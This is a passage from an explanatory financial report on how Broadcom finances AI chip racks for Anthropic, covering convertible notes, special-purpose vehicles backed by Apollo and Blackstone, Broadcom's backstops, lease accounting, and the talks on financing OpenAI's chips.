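The partner would have to want the notes, though. An investor that likes 9% interest and a chance of owning Anthropic shares might take them readily in good times, when Anthropic has little reason to issue any. If Anthropic issued notes because it was short of cash, investors would be more cautious and might ask Broadcom to guarantee part of the debt. Broadcom would then get its cash but still bear some of the risk.

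Anthropic could end up owing money to an investment firm that has no interest in selling it more chips. If Anthropic had trouble paying, that firm would have less reason to be patient than a supplier hoping for future orders from a large customer.

### Whether "loan" is the right word

The note has the same result as if Broadcom had lent Anthropic $6.26 billion in cash and Anthropic had immediately used it to pay Broadcom the rent. The rent is paid, Anthropic owes Broadcom $6.26 billion, and neither company has more or less cash than before. "Loan" is therefore a fair description of the debt, although it wrongly suggests that Anthropic receives money to spend.

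The notes also resemble several other arrangements between a supplier and a customer.

| Arrangement | What the supplier provides | What the customer then owes | How the supplier's exposure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's notes | Credit against a rent bill | The rent, with 9% or 13% interest | It grows until repayment or conversion |
| Cash loan | Cash | The loan, with interest | It stays level if the customer pays the interest in cash |
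| Deferred rent | More time to pay | The same rent, sometimes with interest | It stays level, or grows with any interest |
| Guarantee | A promise to cover an investor's loss | Rent to the investor | It falls as the customer pays |
| Share purchase | Cash | No repayment | It follows the share price |

Deferred rent is the closest of these. In both cases Broadcom supplies the racks now and collects the money later. But a customer that defers its rent still owes rent, and if it never pays, the owner can use its rights under the lease, such as taking the equipment back. Once Anthropic covers a rent bill with a note, it no longer owes that rent. If it later fails to repay the note, Broadcom has a claim for an unpaid debt, and could take back the racks over that default only if the contracts link the note to the lease. In exchange, Broadcom gets interest, the right to convert the note and a claim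 on the parent company. An investor could also take over the note more easily than a late rent bill.

A guarantee, such as Broadcom's backstop for outside investors, costs Broadcom money only if something goes wrong. With a note, Broadcom or its partner goes without the rent from the first day, even if Anthropic is financially healthy. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's possible loss under the first outside financing rises as the racks arrive and then declines as Anthropic makes its payments, whereas the debt on a note grows by 2.25% every quarter until Anthropic repays or converts it.

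In the November share sale, Broadcom bought Anthropic shares at $83 each in cash, which Anthropic can spend however it likes and never has to repay. A note, by contrast, brings Anthropic no cash and starts as a debt. It becomes comparable to a share purchase only if it converts, when Broadcom would in effect have exchanged racks for shares.

The facility is better described as rent that Anthropic can borrow from its landlord than as "a $42 billion loan". The $42 billion is the most Anthropic can borrow, though readers could easily mistake it for an amount already owed.

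### Why arrange the notes and not use them

Companies often arrange credit they hope not to need, because lenders are most willing to promise money before a borrower is in trouble. In March, Anthropic was about to sign a lease with $125.2 billion of rent. It had not yet raised its $65 billion round and could not be sure an IPO would succeed. The notes gave it another way to pay about a third of the rent if those plans failed.

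The plans did not fail. Mowshowitz calculated from the October prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The IPO money came on top of that.

A company with this much cash would normally lose money by using the notes. If Anthropic's spare cash earned an assumed 4% a year, keeping $6.26 billion for a year would bring in $250 million, but interest on a note for the same amount would be $583 million. Anthropic would be $333 million worse off, and Broadcom would also have the right to turn the debt into shares.

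Anthropic might still want to issue notes if it had an urgent use for its cash that it expected to earn more than 9%, such as computing capacity for customers it would otherwise turn away. It might also want to if, for a few quarters, it had to pay for new racks, buildings and power contracts before customers' payments arrived. Notes would cover that gap without a share sale, which could be unattractive if the share price had fallen.

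The 13% rate and the limits after a default make the notes less useful in a severe crisis, so Anthropic would need to use them before its problems became serious.

Even while the facility is unused, Anthropic can't spend the restricted deposit elsewhere. Whether that is a high price for the protection depends on the size of the deposit.

### How much Anthropic has drawn

Anthropic had drawn nothing by August 2, 2026, the end of the period that Broadcom's September filing covers. It expected to issue no notes before its IPO, which closed on November 20.

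The facility was still available shortly before the IPO. On November 10, a one-line item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *Anthropic表示可以向博通发行高达420亿美元的票据* (2026), reported that Anthropic could issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, but did not report that it had issued any. Anthropic's announcement that the IPO had closed did not mention the notes.

Broadcom's results on December 9 are unlikely to settle the matter, because they cover a quarter that ended before the IPO. The next quarter, which should end around January 31, 2027, is the first that could include notes issued after the IPO. Anthropic's accounts for the end of 2026 should also show any notes it issued in the last six weeks of the year.

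## Broadcom's financing platform and its backstop of Anthropic's rent

With the notes, Broadcom supplies the racks and is paid later. Broadcom's financing platform gets it paid much sooner, because outside investors buy the racks and collect Anthropic's rent. In return, Broadcom takes on part of the investors' risk.

Broadcom disclosed the first such deal in its filing for the quarter to May. On June 8, 2026, it arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy AI racks and the leases under which a customer would rent them. The wording suggests that Broadcom had lined up both sets of contracts itself and then found an investor to replace it as buyer and lessor. Broadcom also agreed to backstop the customer's rent to the investor over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion.

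Broadcom did not name the investor or the customer in that filing, but an announcement the next day left little doubt that they were Apollo and Anthropic. By July, capefearadvisors had used the other parties' filings to reconstruct the arrangement in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Anthropic itself had still published nothing about it.

### The platform

Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform on June 9, with Apollo and Blackstone as "initial anchor investors", large investors whose early commitment helps attract others. The platform is meant to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first instalment, led by Apollo in partnership with Blackstone, was $35 billion for more than 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. The racks were to go into sites based on Fluidstack, a data centre company, from mid-2026.

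The platform is closer to a template for a series of separate deals than a pool of money waiting for projects. The announcement did not commit Apollo and Blackstone to financing all 20 gigawatts of Broadcom's racks, which would cost about $700 billion at $35 billion a gigawatt. That is about 30% of the two firms' combined assets under management, since Apollo managed about $1.03 trillion in March and Blackstone more than $1.3 trillion.

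Even the first tranche needed lenders besides Apollo and Blackstone. On May 8, Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) described the two firms as among the private lenders in talks with Broadcom. Apollo's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, later also mentioned "leading global banks" as partners in *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026). Roughly half of the debt went to other investors, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose story Communications Today republished.

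### How the money moves

A special-purpose vehicle stands between the investors and Anthropic.

1. Investors lend money to the vehicle, and its owner adds a small amount of its own.
2. The vehicle pays for the racks. Broadcom gets the price of its chips and networking equipment without waiting for five years of rent.
3. Anthropic uses the racks and pays rent to the vehicle.
4. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay its lenders.
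5. When the leases end, the vehicle still owns the racks.

Some lenders take more risk than others. Citing Bloomberg, *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, by the journalist 董, describes three layers of debt and a thin layer of equity, which is the owner's money.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Who provides it | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 debt | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | A group of banks | Yes |
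| A2 debt | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| B debt | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not reported | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo | No |

These add up to $35.3 billion, slightly more than the headline figure. Atlas invested about 2% of that total and in effect owns the vehicle, and therefore the racks.

The two A layers received private ratings, which go to a deal's investors but not to the public. The ratings were in the middle of the investment-grade range, meaning that rating agencies consider default fairly unlikely. This matters to insurers such as Athene, which owe policyholders money many years from now and prefer high-quality debt that pays out over a similar period. Few insurers would put much money into the unsupported debt of a vehicle whose only tenant is a young AI company. Because Broadcom backs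 this debt, they can base their decision mostly on Broadcom's credit.

Broadcom's support also makes the debt cheaper, which allows the vehicle to charge Anthropic less rent. Broadcom provides that support through its credit standing and has lent no cash. The B debt pays 8.5%, which is 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 debt. If the A2 lenders had also charged 8.5%, the vehicle would have paid another $660 million in interest in the first year. The backstop saves less than that, because B lenders also charge for being repaid after the A lenders, and would do so even without Broadcom's promise.

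According to 董, Meta had already given investors similar protection for Hyperion, its data centre project in Louisiana, in a deal that Morgan Stanley also arranged. The bonds traded much like Meta's own. But Hyperion was for Meta's own use, so Meta could largely prevent a loss by continuing to pay. Whether Broadcom has to cover losses depends on Anthropic's ability to pay.

### The rent needed to repay the debt

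None of the companies has published the rent on these racks, but the debt allows a rough estimate. If the vehicle repays all its lenders in equal quarterly payments over five years, and the A1 debt carries the same 5.75% interest rate as the A2 debt, the payments would be about $1.74 billion a quarter on the A layers and about $280 million on the B layer. That totals about $2.0 billion a quarter, or $40 billion over five years, before any profit for Atlas.

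If rent on a little over 1 gigawatt comes to about $40 billion, Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease would cover a little over 3 gigawatts at the same price, which is near the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing. This estimate is rough because later racks may have a different price and different lenders.

The actual rent could be lower if the investors expect the racks to still have value after five years. 董 wrote that repayment relies mainly on rent and secondarily on the chips' long-term value.

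### If Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic failed to pay rent for a certain period, the vehicle would sell the chips to repay its lenders, 董 reported. If the sale raised less than the vehicle owed on the A1 and A2 debt, Broadcom would pay the whole difference. It would pay nothing to the B lenders or Atlas.

The A layers supplied $30 billion of the $35.3 billion, or 85%. If Anthropic defaulted when investors still had $30 billion in the vehicle, divided in the same proportions, the A lenders' share would be $25.5 billion. If the racks then sold for $10 billion, all of it would go to the A lenders, and Broadcom would owe them the remaining $15.5 billion. The B lenders and Atlas would lose their combined $4.5 billion.

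At other resale prices, the same $30 billion would work out as follows.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A lenders lose | B lenders and Atlas lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25.5 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $15.5 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $5.5 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $25.5 billion | $0 | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $28 billion | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |
| $30 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

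Broadcom loses a dollar for every dollar that the resale price falls below $25.5 billion. The A lenders lose nothing at any price, provided that Broadcom can pay. The B lenders and Atlas lose all their money before Broadcom pays anything, but they supplied only 15% of the total, so their money covers only a small shortfall.

Broadcom said the backstop covers the customer's lease obligations, whereas the reported formula covers a shortfall on the vehicle's debt. Both probably describe the same promise, since the vehicle repays its debt from the rent. The $29 billion maximum fits the debt much better than the rent, which would total about $40 billion if it repaid all the lenders.

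Broadcom's maximum is still $1 billion less than the $30 billion of A debt. One likely reason is that rent on the first racks would already have repaid about $1 billion of that debt by the time the last racks arrived, so Broadcom would never have the full $30 billion at risk.

### What used racks might sell for

What Broadcom would owe after a default depends on whether the racks lose value faster than the rent repays the debt. The next table shows the amount it would owe after the racks were sold, at three assumed rates of decline in their value, which are not forecasts. It uses the repayment schedule above and assumes that all the racks arrive on one day at a cost of $35 billion.

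| Default after | A debt remaining | Racks lose 25% a year | Racks lose 35% a year | Racks lose 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24.7 billion | $0 | $1.9 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 2 years | $19.0 billion | $0 | $4.2 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 3 years | $13.0 billion | $0 | $3.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 4 years | $6.7 billion | $0 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the racks lose 25% of their value a year, they are always worth more than the A debt, and the backstop costs Broadcom nothing. If they lose 50% a year, the most Broadcom would have to pay is about $10 billion, for a default after two years. By then the racks would have lost three quarters of their value, but the rent would have repaid only a little over a third of the A debt.

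A sudden collapse in prices would be worse than any of these cases. The $10 billion sale in the earlier example is less than a third of what the racks cost. If the racks sold for that amount after only one year, Broadcom would owe $14.7 billion, twice as much as in the table's worst case for that year.

The deals provide only indirect evidence of how fast TPU racks lose value. Neither Broadcom's note on the backstop nor the companies' announcements give an expected resale price.

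The Ironwood chips in Anthropic's 2026 racks are already one generation behind. Anthropic's first racks were still arriving in September, by which time Broadcom, according to AlphaSense, had begun production shipments of the newer version 8i for Google. Anyone buying Anthropic's racks second-hand in 2028 would compare them with at least one newer, more efficient generation. Where power is scarce, efficiency could matter more than the purchase price, because an old rack takes up power that a new one could use better.

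TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's GPUs. Many companies already run software on Nvidia hardware and could quickly put used GPUs to work. Few companies know how to run TPUs in their own buildings, because for years Google offered them to outsiders only through its cloud service. AlphaSense listed high-volume deliveries of Ironwood to both Google and Anthropic, so Google already operates the same machines. It could use more of them if it was short of computing capacity, but a sale with only one serious bidder rarely gets a good price.

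The interest rates are weaker evidence of the racks' resale value than they seem. The A lenders have Broadcom's promise, so they have little reason to worry about what used racks would sell for. The B lenders accepted 8.5% without that promise, so they are unlikely to have expected both a default and a poor sale. But they may have thought Anthropic would almost certainly pay, in which case the resale price would barely have affected the rate they asked for.

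The resale price of the racks would also depend on why Anthropic defaulted. If Anthropic lost its customers to a competitor while demand for AI was still growing, other companies would want the capacity and the racks might sell well. If demand for AI fell generally, Anthropic would be more likely to default, its racks would be worth less, and Broadcom's new sales would probably suffer too. An estimate of the backstop's risk based on average resale prices would be too low, because Broadcom would most likely have to pay when prices were below average.

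### Taking over the lease

Under the agreement, Broadcom can take over the lease rather than give up the racks in a bad market. As the tenant, it would owe the rent and could let another company use the racks.

If Anthropic defaulted after one year and the racks were likely to fetch only $10 billion, a sale would cost Broadcom $14.7 billion. Taking over the lease would mean paying the remaining 16 quarters of rent, about $32 billion on the estimate above. Leaving aside the timing of the payments, this would be cheaper than selling if a new user paid Broadcom more than about $17.5 billion over those four years, a little over half of the old rent.

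Broadcom could also spread its payments over four years instead of paying $14.7 billion at once, and it might get a better price later if the market recovered. But it would be risking its own money on a recovery, and the rent would keep repaying the B lenders, whom Broadcom never promised to protect. Those lenders would much prefer this outcome to a sale.

The location could make it harder to find a new user. The racks are in Fluidstack-based sites with their own contracts for space and power. A company that took over those contracts along with the racks could start work quickly. A company that had to move the racks would need its own site with enough power, and it might prefer to fill that site with new chips.

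### The next round: from $100 billion to $63 billion

Broadcom was seeking more money within three months. In August, Dina reported talks on a package that could reach $100 billion, to finance chips for Anthropic and other companies. It would include about $30 billion of junior debt and $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt. A special-purpose vehicle would again be the borrower, and Broadcom would guarantee part of the senior debt.

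On October 2, The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026) put the package at $60 billion, still for Anthropic and others. The deal announced on October 26 was for $63 billion, much less than the largest version discussed in August, and was for Anthropic alone. One possible reason for the smaller size is that Broadcom was by then seeking money for OpenAI's chips separately, so the package would no longer have had to cover them.

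The October deal includes first-lien and second-lien debt. A lien is a legal claim on property, and second-lien lenders get money from a sale of the equipment only after the first-lien lenders have been repaid. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley were arranging the first-lien part, and Blackstone was the sole provider of the "committed portion" of the second-lien part, according to the four companies' announcement. That wording suggests that some of the second-lien money may not yet have been promised.

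Broadcom is giving the vehicle "residual value support" equal to the first-lien part. KSL put that part at about $43.5 billion, which leaves $19.5 billion for the second lien.

| | June deal | October deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35.3 billion | $63 billion |
| Part with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Supported share of the total | 85% | 69% |
| Part that takes losses before Broadcom | $5.3 billion | About $19.5 billion |

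Broadcom took on a larger sum in October, but the equipment's resale value would have to fall further before it had to pay. If the vehicles spent all their money on equipment and Anthropic defaulted on the first day, the June racks would have to sell for at least 85% of their cost for Broadcom to owe nothing, and the October equipment for at least 69%. This assumes that the October support works like the June backstop, with Broadcom paying only what a sale fails to cover. The announcement did not give a formula for the support. It also did not give interest rates, so it is unclear what Blackstone charged for taking so much more of the risk.

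Broadcom's chief financial officer had called such guarantees "modest" in September, but support for $43.5 billion of debt is not modest in size. She may have meant that Broadcom expected to pay little on them. That claim depends on resale prices and Anthropic's finances, and is harder to check.

The banks planned to sell about half of the first-lien debt to the investment-grade bond market, according to 金融界's *博通与美银黑石等达成630亿美元交易，为Anthropic采购芯片提供融资* (2026). The buyers of that debt, worth about $22 billion, would be lending against racks that Anthropic had not yet received. The debt is suitable for that market because of Broadcom's support. 金融界 also reported that Wall Street and Silicon Valley were watching the deal as a test of whether investors would still pay for AI infrastructure amid growing talk of a bubble.

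Even $63 billion will probably not pay for all of Anthropic's chips for 2027. At the $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt that Tan gave for Broadcom's products, it would buy 2 to 3 of the 5 gigawatts that Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy that year. The full 5 would cost $100 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic could pay for some of the difference with its IPO money. Otherwise Broadcom will need to quickly arrange more deals of this size. KSL reported that the rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk.

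The October lenders have committed their money, which is firmer than the talks in August. Deliveries are not due to start until calendar 2027, so in early December the new vehicle should have few or no racks and no rent from Anthropic. Broadcom's annual report for fiscal 2026 should give the first official figure for its maximum exposure under the new support, as the June filing did for the $29 billion.

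## Off-balance-sheet vehicles: whose accounts show the debt

The June and October deals together include about $97.5 billion of debt. The vehicles that buy the racks owe this debt, so it belongs on their balance sheets. Accounting rules determine how much of it also appears in the accounts of Anthropic, which uses the racks; Broadcom, which backs most of the debt; and Apollo, whose affiliate owns the June vehicle.

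An off-balance-sheet vehicle is a legally separate entity whose assets and debts a company leaves off its own balance sheet, even though the company uses the assets or bears some of the risk. The term only makes sense in relation to a particular company, because the same debt can be off Anthropic's balance sheet and on Apollo's.

American rule-makers tightened accounting rules after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy trader that had kept large debts in partnerships it effectively controlled. capefearadvisors classed the June vehicle as a variable interest entity, the rules' term for a single-purpose company with little capital of its own, whose contracts divide control and risk among other parties. The holder of most of the votes normally consolidates an ordinary company. These vehicles have a separate test because votes are a poor guide when the owner has put in about 2% of the money.

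### Who must consolidate a vehicle

A company that consolidates a vehicle adds the vehicle's assets and debts to its own and leaves out any transactions between the two. It must do this if it both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's financial results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from the vehicle. At most one company can meet both conditions.

Anthropic decides how to use the racks but pays rent for that right. If the racks are worth little after five years, the owner bears the loss. Anthropic therefore probably does not meet the exposure test, unless the contracts give it something extra, such as a right to buy the racks cheaply.

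Broadcom clearly has the exposure, with up to $29 billion at stake in the June deal. Its control is harder to judge. It can take over the lease or have the racks sold, which are among the biggest decisions about a vehicle with one tenant, but only after a default. An auditor would have to decide how much those powers count while Anthropic is paying.

Atlas SP Partners, the Apollo affiliate that owns the vehicle, looks like the most natural candidate to show the debt in its accounts, because it takes the first losses and keeps whatever the racks are worth after the lenders are repaid.

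Broadcom does not appear to consolidate the vehicle. In its filing for the quarter to May 3, it reported only a backstop, whereas a company that consolidated the vehicle would report the vehicle's debt on its balance sheet.

Consolidating the June vehicle would raise Broadcom's debt from the $64.9 billion it had on May 3 to $99.4 billion, once lenders had paid in the vehicle's full $34.5 billion. It would also cancel any sale from Broadcom to the vehicle, because a company cannot earn revenue by selling to itself. Broadcom would then report income from the racks only as Anthropic paid rent.

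### How a tenant records a lease

Once the equipment is available, a tenant adds a lease liability to its balance sheet, along with a matching asset for its right to use the equipment. The liability equals the present value of the rent it owes, which gives later payments less weight because money due in five years is less of a burden than money due today.

Anthropic has to record a lease liability and a matching asset for racks it has already received, so Forkast can't be right that it moved the hardware "entirely off its corporate balance sheet" and escaped depreciation. If the whole five-year, $125.2 billion lease began on one day with level rent, the liability would be about $100 billion at a discount rate of 9%, or $108 billion at 5.75%. Anthropic would also write off the asset over that term, which would reduce its profits. If Anthropic does not consolidate the vehicle, only the ownership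 of the racks and the vehicle's own borrowing stay off its balance sheet.

The liability Anthropic records will grow with each batch of racks. Epoch AI reported that lenders are expected to release the June money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, with about $24 billion paid out by summer 2027.

American rules also divide leases into two kinds. A finance lease is close to buying the equipment with borrowed money, and analysts usually count the liability as debt. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting, and many measures of debt leave out its liability, although it is also on the balance sheet. Accountants commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if the present value of the rent is at least 90% of the equipment's value, or if the lease covers at least 75% of the equipment's useful life.

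The June racks are close to the threshold on the first of these tests. Rent of about $2.0 billion a quarter, which would repay all the lenders, has a present value of about $32.6 billion at 8.5%. That is 93% of the racks' $35 billion cost, and rent about 3% lower would bring it below the threshold. The 75% test is easier to meet. A five-year lease meets it if the racks have a useful life of less than about six years and eight months, which seems likely for AI chips.

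If Anthropic paid $6.26 billion of rent by issuing a note to Broadcom, its lease liability would fall and its borrowings would rise by the same amount, leaving its total liabilities unchanged. Its reported debt would still increase if the lease were an operating lease.

Leases that have not begun are a much bigger gap. Anthropic had signed about $50.2 billion of them by the end of 2025 and $321.4 billion by June 30, 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. These leases, for buildings as well as chips, start between 2026 and 2028. Until each lease starts, Anthropic describes it in the notes to its accounts but records no liability, although it has already promised to pay.

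Anthropic's purchase commitments, which also belong in the notes, rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the same six months. Anthropic took on roughly another $245 billion of minimum obligations after June 30. Some of Anthropic's measures overlap, so readers can't add them together. Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic also left an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031 out of its commitments table.

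### How a guarantor records its promise

On its balance sheet, a guarantor records what the guarantee is initially worth, roughly the fee an unrelated party would charge for taking the same risk. In the notes, it discloses the most it could ever have to pay, without subtracting anything it might recover. The $29 billion for the June deal is this maximum, before deducting whatever Broadcom could get by selling the racks.

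The interest rates on the June debt give a rough ceiling for the amount Broadcom would record at the start. If all $30 billion of protected debt had cost the 8.5% that the unprotected lenders get, the vehicle would have paid about $2.3 billion more interest over five years, assuming that all the racks arrived at once. That ceiling is less than a tenth of Broadcom's maximum exposure. Broadcom would have to record more if a default became likely.

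Even that smaller sum was not on Broadcom's May 3 balance sheet, because the company made the deal five weeks later. Broadcom mentioned the deal under "subsequent events", the note for important things that happen after a quarter ends but before the company files its report.

Broadcom told investors about the October deal faster, in a notice it filed a day after the banks announced the deal. KSL reported $43.5 billion of senior debt in that deal. If Broadcom's support could reach that full amount, its maximum support across the two deals would be $72.5 billion, more than all the debt on its balance sheet in May.

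Broadcom also takes customers' unpaid bills off its balance sheet, at much less risk to itself. In the six months to May 3 it sold $2.35 billion of them to financial institutions "on a non-recourse basis", which means the buyers bear the loss if the customers do not pay. In the vehicle deals, Broadcom would bear a large part of any such loss.

Anthropic has also given a much smaller guarantee, backing a data centre provider's power contract for up to $500 million, according to Global Data Center Hub.

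### When a seller can record revenue

According to its filing, Broadcom can record revenue from a contract only if it will probably collect substantially all the money due, and it does so when control of the product passes to the customer. For most of its products this happens in Penang, Malaysia, so Broadcom may record the sale of a chip well before anyone switches on the rack that contains it.

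A vehicle makes the first condition easy to meet, because it pays the seller up front.

A promise about the resale price does not by itself stop the deal from counting as a sale, because the buyer still controls what happens to the equipment. A right or duty for the seller to buy the equipment back could, since the seller would then look more like a lender with the racks as security. Broadcom's option to take over the lease falls somewhere between the two, because it would make Broadcom the tenant while the vehicle remained the owner.

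The seller of the June racks is also uncertain. Broadcom described the racks as "based on custom AI accelerators designed by us" and did not name a seller, while capefearadvisors wrote that the vehicle pays Google. If Google is the seller, Broadcom earns its revenue by supplying Google or a rack builder, and the backstop supports Google's sale. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley described the October purchase as one of Broadcom accelerators and networking products.

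Different rules apply if Broadcom owns the racks and leases them directly to Anthropic. Broadcom can record a sale at the start if the lease passes much the same tests as a tenant's finance lease and Anthropic will probably pay. Otherwise it keeps the racks on its balance sheet and, in an ordinary operating lease, records the rent as revenue over the five years. Payment in notes would make it harder for Broadcom to judge whether Anthropic will pay, because the debt would keep growing and might not fall due for years.

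On May 3, Broadcom could not yet have owned many racks for lease. Its whole business had $2.8 billion of property and equipment and $4.3 billion of inventory, while a gigawatt of racks costs about $35 billion.

None of these rules depends on where the customer got its money, so a sale can meet every condition even if the seller helped arrange the customer's loan. This is part of the dispute over circular financing.

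### Hidden debt and debt that nobody counts

A careful reader of the public filings could find much of what people call hidden debt in these deals, but outside the figure labelled "debt". For example, the $64.9 billion of debt on Broadcom's balance sheet excludes the $29 billion backstop, which Broadcom stated plainly in the same report.

Broadcom's balance sheet also omits a larger item, its binding commitments to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services. These were mostly for inventory, and almost all of the amount was due in fiscal 2027 and 2028. The balance sheet also omits $164.6 billion of future revenue that customers had firmly committed to, including a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators that Broadcom signed in the quarter to May. Neither amount is recorded yet because suppliers have not delivered the goods and Broadcom has not earned the revenue.

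Readers can find an obligation without knowing whose it is. In late May, trade publications estimated the backstop at $30 billion to $31 billion and noted that its limit was undisclosed. Broadcom gave the exact maximum in June but didn't name Anthropic. capefearadvisors found no rule that required the omission and suggested that the reason was either a confidentiality agreement or habit. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, similarly calls its largest customer "Customer A" in its filings.

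How much outsiders can see also depends on the size of the company that files. According to capefearadvisors, Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic and could include that stake in a larger total because it was small relative to Google's results. The investment fund Destiny Tech100 had to name its $100 million holding because that was a large sum for the fund. Google also included its TPU hardware agreements in a $462.3 billion backlog of cloud contracts without giving a figure for Anthropic.

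capefearadvisors concluded that every company had followed the rules, and that investors still had to put the June deal together from several companies' reports. That is a fair criticism of how hard the information is to use, but it also weakens the charge of concealment, since an outsider managed to do it.

Readers who combine the three parties' accounts can easily count the same debt more than once. For the June racks, the vehicle owes $34.5 billion, Anthropic would record a lease liability of about $32.6 billion, and Broadcom reports a maximum exposure of $29 billion. These add up to about $96 billion for equipment that cost $35 billion, because all three figures refer to the same rent. Anthropic pays the rent to the vehicle, the vehicle uses it to repay the lenders, and Broadcom pays only if the rent stops.

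The filings do not give the racks' expected resale value or the sizes and interest rates of the June vehicle's debts. The debt figures come only from people who described the deal to journalists.

### Other vehicles

The best-known earlier example is Meta's Hyperion project. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build it for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the whole site for an initial four years, with options to extend.

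A tenant counts rent for an extension only if it is reasonably certain to stay, so Meta's short lease could let it begin with a liability for just four years of rent on buildings that should last for decades. Investors would not normally accept the risk of Meta leaving that early, so Meta guaranteed them the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. By contrast, Anthropic's five-year chip lease covers most or all of the equipment's useful life, so nearly the whole cost appears in its lease liability.

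Separate vehicles finance the buildings for Anthropic's first racks. Epoch AI counted about $15.2 billion of debt at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack rents this capacity from the owners and supplies it to Anthropic. The debt comes to about $11 billion per gigawatt, less than a third of the chip debt per gigawatt. Google supports the rent on terms that differ by site.

At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

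| Vehicle | Size | Asset | Who backs it | If the tenant leaves or stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, 2025 | About $27 billion | Data centre campus | Meta, the tenant | Meta may owe a capped payment, depending on what the site is then worth |
| Lake Mariner | $3.2 billion of debt | 378-megawatt data centre | Google, an investor in Anthropic and the designer of its chips | Google pays missed rent and takes over the lease, or pays a sum towards the debt |
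| June 2026 chip vehicle | $35.3 billion | TPU racks | Broadcom, a supplier, for $30 billion | Broadcom takes over the lease, or the racks are sold and it covers the protected lenders' shortfall |
| October 2026 chip vehicle | $63 billion | Accelerators and networking equipment | Broadcom, for about $43.5 billion | Broadcom supports the equipment's resale value, up to the senior debt |

The type of asset affects how much a guarantor could recover. A data centre with a power connection can take new chips and new tenants, whereas the chip vehicles own equipment that loses value every year.

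capefearadvisors reported that TeraWulf had disclosed a 20-year lease with Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19 billion. TeraWulf expected "an investment-grade credit" to support the payments but did not name the guarantor.

### How much debt, and who chose the risk

In August, Epoch AI counted nearly $50 billion in chip and building debt for Anthropic. The October deal brings the total to about $113 billion. An earlier Forkast headline put the chip debt alone at $71 billion in 60 days, but that figure included a second deal that was still preliminary. These figures cover only Anthropic, so the total for the industry must be considerably larger.

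Moody's warning about doing several such deals quickly applies especially to backstops, because each one adds to what Broadcom might owe but hardly changes its reported debt. Broadcom announced its second large backstop less than five months after the first.

Defenders reply that the vehicles place the risk with professional investors who have agreed to bear it. Epoch AI argued that keeping one lease, one set of racks and one group of debts in a separate company shows everyone who gets paid first and when Broadcom has to step in. Lenders can examine that company without judging the rest of Anthropic's business. They also release their money as racks arrive, so they always have equipment to claim. Some lenders accepted the risk of an Anthropic default without Broadcom's protection, in return for a higher rate.

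In June, though, those lenders provided only 13% of the debt. The other lenders mostly took the risk that Broadcom would fail, which is much easier to accept. The October deal fits the defence better because about 31% of the money has no support from Broadcom.

It is also less clear that everyone exposed to the debt chose to be. Apollo's group arranged the June vehicle, owns it and bought some of its senior debt through the insurer Athene. Athene's managers chose that investment, but its policyholders, who have to be paid from that money, had no say. Broadcom's shareholders did not vote on each backstop either. They can sell their shares if they dislike the risk, but they need to read the notes to the accounts to know about it.

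## The $50 billion and more sought for OpenAI's chips

Broadcom has also approached Apollo and Blackstone, which led the June financing for Anthropic, about funding for OpenAI. On October 7, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion for the custom chip it develops with OpenAI.

Broadcom itself is lending to Anthropic through Anthropic's notes. For OpenAI, it would instead arrange a loan from outside lenders, and would lose money on that loan only if it had promised to cover some of the lenders' losses.

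### What journalists reported in October

Scott (2026) reported in *Broadcom, Oracle And SpaceX Seek Tens Of Billions In Private Credit* that the talks were at an early stage and the size of the deal could change. One person told the Journal that the money could pay for several gigawatts of OpenAI's chips and that the deal might close before the end of the year. A news brief by 第一财经, *博通计划为OpenAI定制芯片项目融资逾500亿美元* (2026), gave the same amount and two lenders.

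Bloomberg reported a much smaller figure on October 8. Its sources said the two companies might seek about $30 billion of debt but had not begun a formal process, according to 龙 in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*. Broadcom, OpenAI and Blackstone declined to comment.

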